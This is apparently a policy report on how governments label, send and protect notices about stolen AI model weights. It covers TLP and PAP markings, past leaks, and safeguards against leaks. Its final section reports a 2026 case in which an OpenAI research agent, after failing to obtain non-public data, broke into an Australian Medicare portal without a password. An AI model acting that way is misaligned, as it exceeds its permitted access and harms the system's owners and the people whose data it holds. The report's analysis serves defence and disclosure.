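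> In this notice, "organisation" means the recipient state's foreign ministry and its national cyber response team. It does not include other ministries, the armed forces, the intelligence services or state-owned companies.

The exclusion of intelligence services is the limit recipients are least likely to respect. Few governments would keep news of a stolen frontier model from their own intelligence services, and the sender would have no way to check. The sender should leave out any detail that would do serious harm if a foreign intelligence service obtained it.

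If a notice is marked AMBER, whether the recipient may tell AI developers on its territory depends on who received it. For teams with national responsibility, FIRST counts "stakeholders and constituents" as clients, so a national cyber response team can probably brief local developers. A foreign ministry provides no cybersecurity services, so it has no clients in this sense. CISA counts only constituents that have a legal agreement with it, which could exclude a new AI company that has never signed one.

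Even a developer that does receive the notice may be unable to use it. Many developers keep their weights on another company's cloud, and that company may hold the logs that would reveal a thief. But CISA does not let a company that buys in cybersecurity or other services pass AMBER information to its suppliers without permission. French policy is more generous, and ANSSI (2022), the French national cybersecurity agency, lets recipients of its own AMBER information share it with outside contractors. The sender can avoid the question by naming the companies:

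> TLP:AMBER. The national cyber response team may give this part to the AI developers listed in Annex 1 and to the cloud companies that store their weights. It must mark each copy TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The companies may use it only to protect model weights and may not send it to offices or affiliates in other countries.

The largest cloud companies and several developers operate across borders. The Belgian centre lets recipients share AMBER reports with subsidiaries, so a notice to one European government could reach a company's staff on another continent without anyone breaking a rule. CISA advises senders to consider that a recipient's security provider may be foreign. The Belgian centre notes that a sender can add limits that exclude particular states.

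RED has a different problem, because it restricts information to individuals and a notice goes to an institution. Read literally, a duty officer who receives a RED notice at night cannot tell her minister. Senders who need RED should name the readers:

> TLP:RED. Only the duty officer, the head of the national cyber response team and the minister may read this part.

It may also be unclear who the source is, because the developer may have labelled its own report. If the developer sent the report to its government as AMBER+STRICT, the government needs the developer's permission before copying any of it into a notice. AMBER might not solve this, because it allows sharing with clients and a foreign government is probably not a client. A ministry should therefore ask for permission when it receives the report, before it needs to send a notice.

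Rules on classified information identify the source more clearly. ECCC's *Security rules for protecting sensitive non-classified and EU classified information* (2024), which govern the EU's cybersecurity competence centre, define the originator as the EU body, state or international organisation under whose authority the information was created or introduced. A notice can borrow this approach:

> The Government of [state] is the source of this notice and may consent to wider sharing of any part of it, including the parts supplied by the developer.

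The GREEN marking needs a definition of "community". One model could be the ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook*, which covers a sharing group run by European financial companies and central banks. It excludes authorities acting as regulators or supervisors, so membership depends partly on role. Developers might speak more freely about a theft in a group with a similar rule, since the same government may employ both the team that helps them and the regulator that could fine them.

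### What a label cannot do

FIRST states in its standard that TLP is not a classification system. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes it as a scheme for sensitive but unclassified information. Marking a notice TLP:RED does not require recipients to store it in a safe or limit it to readers with security clearance, and a state secret needs a classification marking whatever its TLP colour. FIRST also left out rules on encryption and states that the labels have no effect on freedom-of-information laws.

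ANSSI fills part of this gap for its own documents. For more sensitive material, it recommends that the sender and recipient agree on terms before any transfer, encrypt the information in transit, restrict access to stored copies, and record transfers and who reads the information. It can also require recipients to destroy information they no longer use. A weight-breach agreement could attach similar measures to each label.

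A label does not legally bind anyone by itself. Tom Millar, who advises CISA and co-chairs the FIRST group responsible for TLP, counted this as a strength in *On Nov. 1, CISA Upgrades to Traffic Light Protocol 2.0*, because people in very different organisations and countries can use the labels without first agreeing on a legal framework. His argument works well for response teams that exchange information every week and would soon notice a partner who ignored the labels. Governments that distrust each other and may exchange one notice in five years are under much less pressure to respect them.

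Under the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), the US federal government follows TLP markings on cybersecurity information that people and organisations share voluntarily, "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". In *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024), the Office of the National Cyber Director acknowledged that the government had to be clearer about how it handles such information.

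A foreign government should not rely too heavily on this guidance. It covers voluntary sharing, so it might not apply to a notice required by a treaty, and any conflicting law takes priority. The Biden administration issued it in October 2024, so a sender would be wise to ask whether current officials still apply it.

US agencies also have a marking with more legal weight, "controlled unclassified information". It covers material that does not qualify for classification but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. If a notice qualifies, officials can add this marking on receipt and keep the sender's TLP label beside it.

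The EU's 2024 cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity require everyone who receives information under them to protect it at the confidentiality level the originator set. The EU agency for energy regulators, ACER, lists the other duties in its *Guidelines for the entities on information exchange mechanisms* (2025). Only people who need the information may have access to it, and they must keep it secret and use it only for their work under the rules. Sharing it with a third party outside the rules requires the originator's written agreement.

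This is the best model here for a weight-breach agreement, because the sender still picks a simple label and the law makes it binding. The agreement would need only one clause, requiring each party to follow the label on a notice and the limits written beside it. Until such a clause exists, the sender should also write that it provides the notice in confidence, as it would under the CPPNM, because a recipient could argue that a colour alone does not bind it.

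### The Permissible Actions Protocol

A recipient can obey a TLP label and still warn the thief. Suppose a notice gives the address of a server to which the thief sent stolen weights. An engineer at another developer blocks the address and tells nobody. If the thief was using the same server against that developer, the thief's connection fails, and the thief learns that someone has identified the server.

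The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) deals with this by limiting what recipients do with information. It appeared in 2016 in MISP, an open-source platform that response teams use to exchange indicators of compromise. ANSSI puts a PAP label beside the TLP label on its operational information and defines four levels:

- **PAP:RED** allows only work that the intruder cannot see, on systems reserved for investigation. The engineer may search a copy of old logs for the address on an isolated machine.
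- **PAP:AMBER** also allows passive work on ordinary systems. The engineer may set an alarm for the address or look it up in an online database but may not block it.
- **PAP:GREEN** allows visible steps that do not intrude on the attacker's systems, so the engineer may block the address.
- **PAP:CLEAR** allows anything lawful.

ANSSI's *Frequently asked questions* show how easily someone could break these limits by accident. PAP:AMBER prohibits recipients from uploading a suspicious file to an online scanning service that may share it, but many engineers do this by habit. Software can also break the limits. One GitHub user asked for a change to MISP because hovering over an entry could trigger an automatic lookup, which might go to an outside service.

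ANSSI permits only eight of the sixteen possible TLP and PAP pairs. It does not allow TLP:GREEN with PAP:RED, presumably because a whole community is unlikely to avoid alerting the intruder. It allows TLP:AMBER with PAP:RED for cases where several organisations must prepare before the intruder suspects that the intrusion has been noticed.

PAP has a serious cost after a weight breach. Under PAP:AMBER or PAP:RED, defenders watch without blocking, so the thief could copy a second developer's weights while investigators gather evidence about the first theft. No arrest is obviously worth that. The limit therefore needs an expiry time and an exception:

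> This notice is PAP:AMBER until 18:00 UTC on 9 June, then PAP:GREEN. Recipients may block at any time if they see an attempt to reach model weights.

The existing levels also do not specify what a recipient may do with a suspected copy of the stolen model. A foreign testing institute that finds an unfamiliar chatbot might want to send it questions and compare its answers with the stolen model's. PAP:AMBER would forbid this if the thief runs the service, since it rules out even indirect contact with the intruder's systems. Whether PAP:GREEN allows it is arguable, and another GitHub user complained that this level describes what is allowed but not what is prohibited. A notice should state in words whether recipients may question a suspected copy, because a burst of unusual test questions could alert the thief.

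### Labels that software can read

Large numbers of indicators usually travel between computers, and the labels have to travel with them. The main format for this is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). In June 2021 the standards body OASIS approved version 2.1, which builds on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security (OASIS, 2021). A STIX file stores each item, such as an address or a description of an attacker, as a separate object that can carry its own marking.

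The sender can mark a whole object or single fields inside it. In an example from OASIS's *Using Granular Markings*, a fictional bank records an email used in an attack in one object and what it knows about the attacker in another, and marks the entire second object RED. A government could separate its indicators from its evidence about the thief in the same way.

FIRST leaves the use of TLP in automated exchanges to the people who design them, and implementations vary. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Data Markings*, the company's software applies the strictest colour when an object has several and does not support labels on single fields. A sender cannot know which software every recipient runs, so giving each detail its own labelled object is safer than relying on field labels.

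PAP labels are even less dependable. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* (2022) adds them to STIX 2.1 as an extension, which a recipient's software may not recognise. A system that ignored the label could load a list of addresses and block them all within minutes. The covering message should therefore repeat the limit in words.

Automated systems are also slow to adopt new labels. Millar expected CISA's automated indicator feed to move to TLP 2.0 in March 2023, but CISA (2022) gave the date as October 2024. The older version of TLP has no separate AMBER+STRICT label. When systems do support the labels, software can enforce some limits. MISP attaches short tags such as "tlp:amber" to its entries, and IETF's *MISP taxonomy format* (2025) describes using such tags to filter entries and trigger actions. A response team could use them to stop its system from forwarding a restricted notice.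 OASIS (2023) has also published a way to carry the US marking for controlled unclassified information in STIX.

### A label for each detail

The table below assigns a TLP label and a permitted action to each kind of detail in a weight-breach notice. These assignments are inferences from the guidance above and from the earlier sorting of details by who can use them. They assume that the sender has defined "organisation" and "community" and does not suspect the recipients of the theft.

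| Detail | TLP label | Permitted action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity | AMBER+STRICT | PAP:AMBER: assess the threat without contacting suspected copies | Agencies need the name, but companies can prepare from the capabilities alone |
| Attacks the model could assist | AMBER | PAP:GREEN: strengthen defences | Likely targets have to act, and their doing so reveals little about the investigation |
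| Period of access | AMBER | PAP:AMBER: search logs for those weeks | Other developers can look for the same thief without being noticed |
| Category of entry route | GREEN | PAP:GREEN: check for similar weaknesses | Competent thieves already know the categories |
| Specific flaw, no fix yet | AMBER+STRICT, sent to the vendor and affected developers | PAP:GREEN: use a workaround or switch the product off | Engineers must work together, but a wider circle might include a second thief |
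| Specific flaw, fix released | CLEAR | PAP:CLEAR: install the fix and tell others | The fix itself shows attackers what changed |
| Indicators, thief unaware | AMBER+STRICT | PAP:AMBER: search and set alarms; block only to protect weights | Blocking would prompt the thief to change servers |
| Indicators, thief aware | GREEN | PAP:GREEN: block | Secrecy gains little, and more defenders can use the list |
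| Ways to recognise the stolen model | AMBER+STRICT, sent to cloud companies | PAP:AMBER: compare without alerting the customer | The thief could retrain the model to remove the signs |
| Name of a suspected insider | RED, sent to a named police officer | PAP:RED: check police records offline | The suspect could flee or hide copies |
| Monitoring gaps, exact file size, intelligence sources | None: leave out | None | Recipients rarely need these, and a label cannot undo a leak |

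The AMBER+STRICT rows are less restrictive than they look because CISA lets recipients use such information to protect outside organisations, as long as they do not share it with those organisations. For example, a national team that receives an address could look for it in the traffic of companies it already monitors.

### Common marking errors

Drafters often put one label on a whole document. If a twelve-page notice names one insider, the sender then has to mark all of it RED, including the advice that every developer should read. FIRST lets senders mark where each label starts and ends, so one notice can carry several. A tear line is simpler. The sender clears everything below the line for wider sharing, so the recipient can cut off the sensitive part above it and forward the rest without asking.

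If a sender marks everything RED to be safe, the recipient gets a warning that nobody can act on. Officials who receive several such notices may start to ignore the label and share whatever they judge harmless. Notices that do need RED would then lose their protection too.

CISA treats information shared in conversation as TLP:CLEAR if the speaker gives no label. By that convention, an official who phones a foreign colleague about a theft without giving a label has allowed the colleague to tell anyone. The label should come before the facts in a call, as FIRST requires it directly before the text in an email. In documents, it belongs at the top and bottom of every page because people forward single pages.

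FIRST requires TLP labels to stay in their original form in every language, so a French or Chinese version of a notice should still read "TLP:AMBER". A translated colour can look like an ordinary adjective, and software will not recognise it. China's 2017 emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents grades warnings from blue to red by severity, so an official who knows that system could also take a translated red label to mean extreme danger and circulate the notice urgently. China's national response team joined FIRST in 2002 and would probably read the label correctly, but a diplomat might see the notice first.

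Recipients may interpret the same label differently. On ANSSI's own documents, TLP:RED allows sharing within a legal entity on a need-to-know basis, while FIRST limits RED to individual recipients. ANSSI applies FIRST's definition to documents from elsewhere, but a French recipient used to the domestic definition could forget this and show a foreign RED notice to the whole team. Conversely, a foreign official who receives a French RED notice might keep it from colleagues whom the French wanted to warn. Including the line "TLP labels have the meanings in FIRST's version 2.0" in the notice prevents both mistakes.

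## How notices leak or are used for attack

A TLP label works only if the recipient obeys it. Even then, an intruder who breaks into the recipient's computers can read a RED notice as easily as a GREEN one, and a recipient can keep a notice to itself while using it to attack someone else. No leak of a weight-breach notice has become public, and governments may not have sent any yet. The closest evidence comes from offices that hold similar secrets, such as the defences of chemical plants or the details of unfixed software flaws.

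### Theft from the recipient

CISA protects American civilian government networks, so a foreign notice about stolen weights could easily end up with CISA. In January 2024 an intruder got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, chemical plants had used the system to report the quantities of dangerous chemicals they held, where their security features were, and which types of barrier and alarm they used. They had also submitted personal details of staff so that the government could check them for links to terrorism.

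The intruder entered through an Ivanti remote-access appliance and installed a web shell on it. A web shell is a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine, and the intruder used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. It found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the appliance or copied any data. CISA had also encrypted the files, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. CISA therefore confirmed the intrusion and possible access to the files, but not that anyone read them. These findings are reassuring, but they do not prove that the files went unread, because an intruder who controls a machine can often erase the traces.

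CISA knew of the danger, having ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti products by 22 January, the day before the intrusion began. The plants then waited months for a formal warning. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reports that CISA first officially disclosed the breach in June 2024, although officials had acknowledged it to reporters in March. A notifying state could wait just as long to learn that an intruder may have read its notice, unless its agreement with the recipient sets a deadline.

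In 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, attempted a cyber operation against the OPCW, whose confidentiality rules are among the strictest in any treaty. They stayed at a hotel next to its headquarters in The Hague and parked a hired car in the hotel car park with the boot facing the building. The boot held equipment for intercepting the organisation's Wi-Fi traffic and login codes, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April with British help, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Dutch government then expelled the four men.

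The Dutch statement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), described the officers as "preparing to hack into OPCW networks". There is no public evidence that they obtained any files. The Dutch government announced the operation on 4 October, almost six months after disrupting it, and briefed the OPCW's Director-General that day, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* (2018). Russia's Foreign Ministry denied the allegations, according to a CBS News report quoted on the blog Joe.My.God. (2018).

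Dutch officials said Russian intelligence officers tried to hack the OPCW's Wi-Fi in 2018, when the organisation was dealing with the poisoning in Britain of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for the British. They said the team also planned to visit a Swiss laboratory that analysed samples for the OPCW. A confidentiality rule binds the OPCW and its staff but doesn't stop outsiders from intercepting its communications, and every laboratory or contractor that holds a copy of confidential information is another possible target.

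The third theft is the most recent and the least clear. On 1 December 2026 Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, said that attackers had stolen data from government networks, according to 95.5 WSB's *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). The same day the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said that a breach of her ministry's export permit system had affected about 125,000 documents, and that the ministry had notified the roughly 4,600 people and organisations concerned. The ministry discovered the breach on 25 November.

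Neither minister said that the attackers had copied those 125,000 documents. The Straits Times' *Carney says hackers breached some Canadian government data* attributes that claim to unnamed sources of the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke only of "some data compromise", a phrase also reported in *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026). Anand's update left out the contents of the documents, whether anyone had copied them, who the attackers were and how they got in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents*. Officials said that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools.

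The documents are probably sensitive, because the permit system mainly handles military goods and technology. Nearly 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permits submitted in 2025 concerned munitions, according to Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*. A weight-breach notice sent through diplomatic channels would arrive at the same ministry, though nothing public suggests that the attackers reached its diplomatic files.

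A company whose papers were in the system cannot tell from the word "affected" whether a thief now has them. A notifying state would have the same difficulty if a recipient of its notice were breached. Its agreement with the recipient should therefore require the recipient to say whether the intruder could open the notice, did open it or copied it, and how sure the recipient is. The notifying state needs this information to decide whether to change passwords, move an informer or warn a vendor.

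### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given antivirus companies and similar security firms advance details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so that they can prepare defences before attackers can study the patch. The material is far more detailed than a government notice would be. At the time of the 2012 leak, it included step-by-step instructions for triggering a flaw and working code, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Microsoft still occasionally offers its partners such code.

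In March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later the company learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* that the code's details appeared to match what Microsoft had given MAPP partners under a non-disclosure agreement. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised his own work in the code, which also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. He had submitted his work through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The initiative denied any leak.

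In May Microsoft removed the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from the programme for breaking its agreement. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) said that Microsoft had tightened its controls but gave no details. Microsoft did not explain how it had identified DPTech, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*, and DPTech's motive remains unknown. The leaked code made computers crash, but Microsoft knew of no public version that let an attacker take one over.

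The 2025 case did more damage, but nobody has publicly proved a leak. A researcher demonstrated the key SharePoint flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative as saying that Microsoft briefed MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, a day before the first patch. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China for much of the hacking that followed.

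Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the briefings to build the attack. He pointed to the dates, the amount of attack traffic coming from China, and the attack's success in getting around a patch released a day later. The last point is the most suggestive, but attackers who understood the flaw better than Microsoft's engineers could have done this without a briefing. The origin of the traffic is weak evidence because attackers can route it through any country. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* dates the contest to May, so news of the flaw could also have spread by other routes in the weeks before the attack. Microsoft said it was investigating and named no company.

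Microsoft nevertheless limited access to the programme in July 2025 for members in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. They now receive a general written description at the same time as the patch and no longer get attack code, as Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* explains. Childs called the change positive "if a bit late", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

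Because the restriction depends on a country's law, Microsoft did not have to prove who leaked. A government could use the same approach and give less detail to any state whose companies must report software flaws to officials. This is easier to defend in public than a list of suspects. But the method penalises honest firms. A Chinese antivirus company that never leaked anything now starts work at the same time as the attackers, so its customers have less protection in the meantime.

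### China's two-day reporting rule

Microsoft made its change because of Chinese regulations on flaws in network products, which have been in force since September 2021. A company that supplies software or hardware in China must report a flaw in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The ministry's platform passes the reports to a police notification centre and to the national cyber response team, CNCERT/CC. The regulations also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

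The regulations' stated purpose is defensive. According to their first article, they aim to standardize how flaws are discovered, reported, repaired and published, and to prevent cybersecurity risks. They forbid anyone to use flaws to endanger networks. A short deadline helps a regulator chase slow vendors, and most of the text concerns getting fixes to users.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 paper by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, covers where the reports go and is based on public documents. It found that CNCERT/CC shares flaw reports with partners that include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Other partners were the security company Beijing Topsec and a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, both with past links to military hacking. The paper shows that people who attack networks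 could see the reports, but not which ones they saw or whether they used any.

Microsoft's 2022 report on digital threats offers some indirect support. Microsoft said that groups based in China had used more previously unknown flaws in the year after the regulations took effect, and that the reporting duty was a likely reason. But many groups were using more unknown flaws in those years, so the timing alone doesn't show that the duty caused the increase.

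Chinese officials have shown that they want the reports early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told the foundation that maintains it, as is ordinary practice outside China. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

Other governments collect flaws too. In 2023 more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter warning that intelligence services could exploit the reports that the Cyber Resilience Act would require, and that thieves would want to steal them. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. The NSA kept one Windows flaw for years until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it, which others used in the WannaCry attack of 2017. The Chinese rule differs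 because it covers all flaws in a company's own products, including those no attacker has found, and because the intelligence service is documented as one of the partners.

The rule matters to a drafter even when China is not a recipient. If the vendor in the earlier remote-login example also sells its product in China, it must, on an ordinary reading of the regulations, report the flaw to the Chinese government within two days of hearing about it from the developer. The developer's government can therefore lose control of information about the flaw within a week, even if it leaves the flaw out of every notice. It cannot prevent this, but it can make sure that other developers have a workaround before the two days run out.

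### How the risk grows with each recipient

Arithmetic gives a rough idea of what each extra recipient costs. Suppose that every recipient has the same chance, p, of leaking a notice, and that one leak has no bearing on another. One recipient keeps the notice safe with probability 1 − p. All n recipients keep it safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

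If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of leaking a notice, the chance that at least one of six recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. For thirty recipients, it is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

| Number of recipients | If each leaks with probability 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 47% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

These values of p are invented. Nobody knows how often governments leak confidential notices from other states, partly because a thief can read one without being detected. The table is still useful for comparing choices. Thirty careful recipients at 1% carry about the same risk as six careless ones at 5%, so helping recipients store notices properly can reduce the risk as much as sending them to fewer recipients.

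Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If five recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking and a sixth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%, compared with about 5% without the sixth. A sender who wants to reduce the risk should first look for the recipient most likely to leak, and only then at the total number.

Real leaks are not independent either. If thirty governments stored the notice behind the same faulty appliance, and that appliance were the only way in, either all the copies would leak or none would. The chance of at least one leak would then be 5%, compared with 79% in the table. Real cases fall between these extremes, so the formula probably overstates the risk for long lists of similar recipients. Shortening such a list also reduces the risk by less than the table implies, because the remaining recipients share the same weakness.

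A notice's contents also affect p. Few people would break into a ministry for a notice that only reports a theft, but one that describes an unfixed flaw at frontier developers is worth stealing. The formula leaves out recipients who use the information for attacks themselves. If the sender expects a recipient to do that, the number of other recipients hardly matters.

### Safeguards for sending and storing notices

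Sending less is the only safeguard that works against both thieves and hostile recipients, because nobody can steal or misuse what the sender left out. It also hinders defenders the most, since they lose the same details. Microsoft's compromise of giving a general description on the day of the patch may now protect less than it did in 2025. In *Vulnerability shielding* (November 2026), Microsoft warns that attackers can turn a flaw into a working attack within hours, and that 38% of critical exposures remain unpatched for more than five days. Microsoft published these figures alongside a description of its own protective product, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. Even so, if a description is enough to build an attack, a sender who wants to protect an unfixed flaw has to leave out the product's name and the type of error as well as the code.

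A sender can also let officials read a notice without keeping a copy. Microsoft did something similar in China, where it ran centres that let officials inspect its source code for hidden back doors. It said in 2025 that it had retired the centres and that nobody had visited them since 2019 (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, 2025). For a weight breach, the sender's embassy could show the notice to two or three named officials. This suits an account of who the thief might be, which a minister needs to read only once. It does not suit a list of network addresses, which engineers have to load into their systems, and it does not protect a secret that is easy to remember, such as a product name.

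Changing a few words or the spacing in each copy, and recording which recipient got which version, helps the sender trace a leak. The markers in the 2012 code showed it came from Microsoft's material, but no public evidence shows they identified DPTech, so a sender needs a different mark for every recipient. Someone who expects marks can remove them. When Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the EU–US trade negotiations in 2016, it said its copies had been treated to make them traceable and that it had retyped them. An AI system can now reword a whole notice in seconds.

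If a thief never publishes the notice, the sender will not see the marks. To detect such a theft, the sender could put a different decoy server address in each copy and watch for connections to it. But an honest engineer might connect while checking the list, and recipients would have reason to distrust a safety warning that contains false information. A sender that uses decoys should tell recipients that some entries are there to detect leaks. Even a clear match shows only which copy leaked. The recipient may have been robbed, and accusing it of betrayal would discourage it from reporting the next break-in.

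Ordinary email is a poor place for a notice. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read email accounts at the US State Department, and a Senate staff member said they took about 60,000 messages. A recipient can keep the full notice on a network with no internet connection and move only the indicators to the systems that need them. This slows people down, so someone will be tempted to photograph the screen or retype a paragraph into an email. A sender can reduce the temptation by providing a short version that recipients may keep on connected systems. Encryption helps if the keys are stored separately, as they were in the chemical security system.

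Each notice should have a deletion date, because a copy can leak for as long as it exists. If a copy had a 5% chance of leaking each year, again an invented figure, the chance over three years would be about 14%. The law behind the US chemical security programme lapsed in July 2023, but six months later the intruder reached a system that still held the plants' plans. Most details in a weight-breach notice go out of date in less than six months. Some recipients cannot legally destroy official records, and backups often survive a deletion, so the sender should ask beforehand what will remain and for how long. A government that must keep a record could keep a one-line entry showing that it received the notice, and return the notice itself.

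Recipients must be able to tell that a notice is genuine. In November 2021 someone abused a fault in an FBI website to send thousands of false cyberattack warnings from a real FBI address. A false weight-breach notice could persuade a cloud company to shut off a customer that has not been breached, or persuade a developer to open a malicious file presented as a list of indicators of compromise. Recipients should confirm each notice by calling a number agreed in advance. Until investigators are sure that the thief has gone, the sender should not ask the developer to email its report or add officials to the company's chat system, because a thief who can still read the developer's messages would see the notice before any recipient did.

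### Telling a rival anyway

A government may have reason to notify a state it distrusts, even if the SharePoint attacks make it inclined to say nothing. The thief may next target that state's developers and power companies, and a criminal group with a frontier model is a danger to both countries. The servers or suspects may also be in that state's territory, where only its police can act.

Silence could also cause a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose criminals use a stolen American model to attack a Chinese port, and Chinese investigators recognise the model. Without an earlier notice, they may conclude that an American agency carried out the attack. A notice received two months earlier would give them another explanation, although suspicious officials might see it as an alibi prepared in advance. This is an inference, since no such attack is publicly known, but the risk of such a misunderstanding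 is the best reason to use a channel like the one between the United States and China before anyone uses the stolen model.

Terrorism warnings show that a government can alert an adversary without revealing much. When US intelligence agencies learn that someone intends to kill or seriously injure a person, their policy is to warn that person unless doing so would endanger a source. The United States privately warned Iran before an Islamic State bombing in Kerman in January 2024. Two months later it warned Russia of a planned attack on a large gathering, about two weeks before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. President Vladimir Putin had dismissed such warnings as blackmail a few days before the shooting. The warnings did not prevent either attack, but there is no public sign that the United States lost an informer because of them.

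Notifying a rival state of a weight breach carries risks that a terrorism warning does not. The rival's intelligence service learns that criminals have a copy of a valuable model, and might try to buy it. If the notice describes in detail what the model can do, the rival's developers would also learn which results are worth pursuing.

Because of these risks, the notice to the rival should be short. It can report that someone has copied a model's weights, list the kinds of attack to prepare for, and give a contact. It should leave out the flaw until the vendor has released a fix, and leave out indicators unless the sender wants help with a particular server. If investigators suspect the rival, the sender can replace exposed passwords and move anyone at risk before sending the notice.

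## Checking that secrecy is not hiding too much

A government can use any safeguard against leaks to conceal its own failures. An official may leave a monitoring gap out of a notice because disclosing it would help another thief, or because a minister told parliament last year that the monitoring worked. The receiving state gets the same notice either way and cannot see what is missing.

Governments have several motives for withholding more than security requires. The developer or its regulator may have ignored warnings about a weakness for months. The company may be a national favourite about to sell shares, which would tempt officials to describe its best model only as "a language model" and the stolen weights as "files". A government that expects blame for what the thief does next has a reason to report late and to understate what the model can do. The CPPNM's exception for state security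 includes no test for telling these motives from legitimate ones.

An omission of this kind can last for decades. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and nine men died. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy. It described poor maintenance, including a missing modification meant to prevent engine fires, and contained little about the equipment. A federal appeals court still declined to reopen the case in 2005. The families could not prove bad faith even with the full report, because the Air Force could have been protecting details of the aircraft itself.

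### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody stole model weights, and the notice came from a company rather than a state, but the case is useful because parliament later made both the company and the government explain their silence.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

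| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
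| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | The government gives parliament the emails and texts, at Senator Fatima Payman's request |

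The email was fairly informative. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read parts of program files and settings, and had created a small test file. It also said its review had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency's head of cybersecurity then alerted colleagues to "a potential vulnerability". That wording may have slowed the response, since a break-in usually needs faster action than a flaw. It also didn't help that staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

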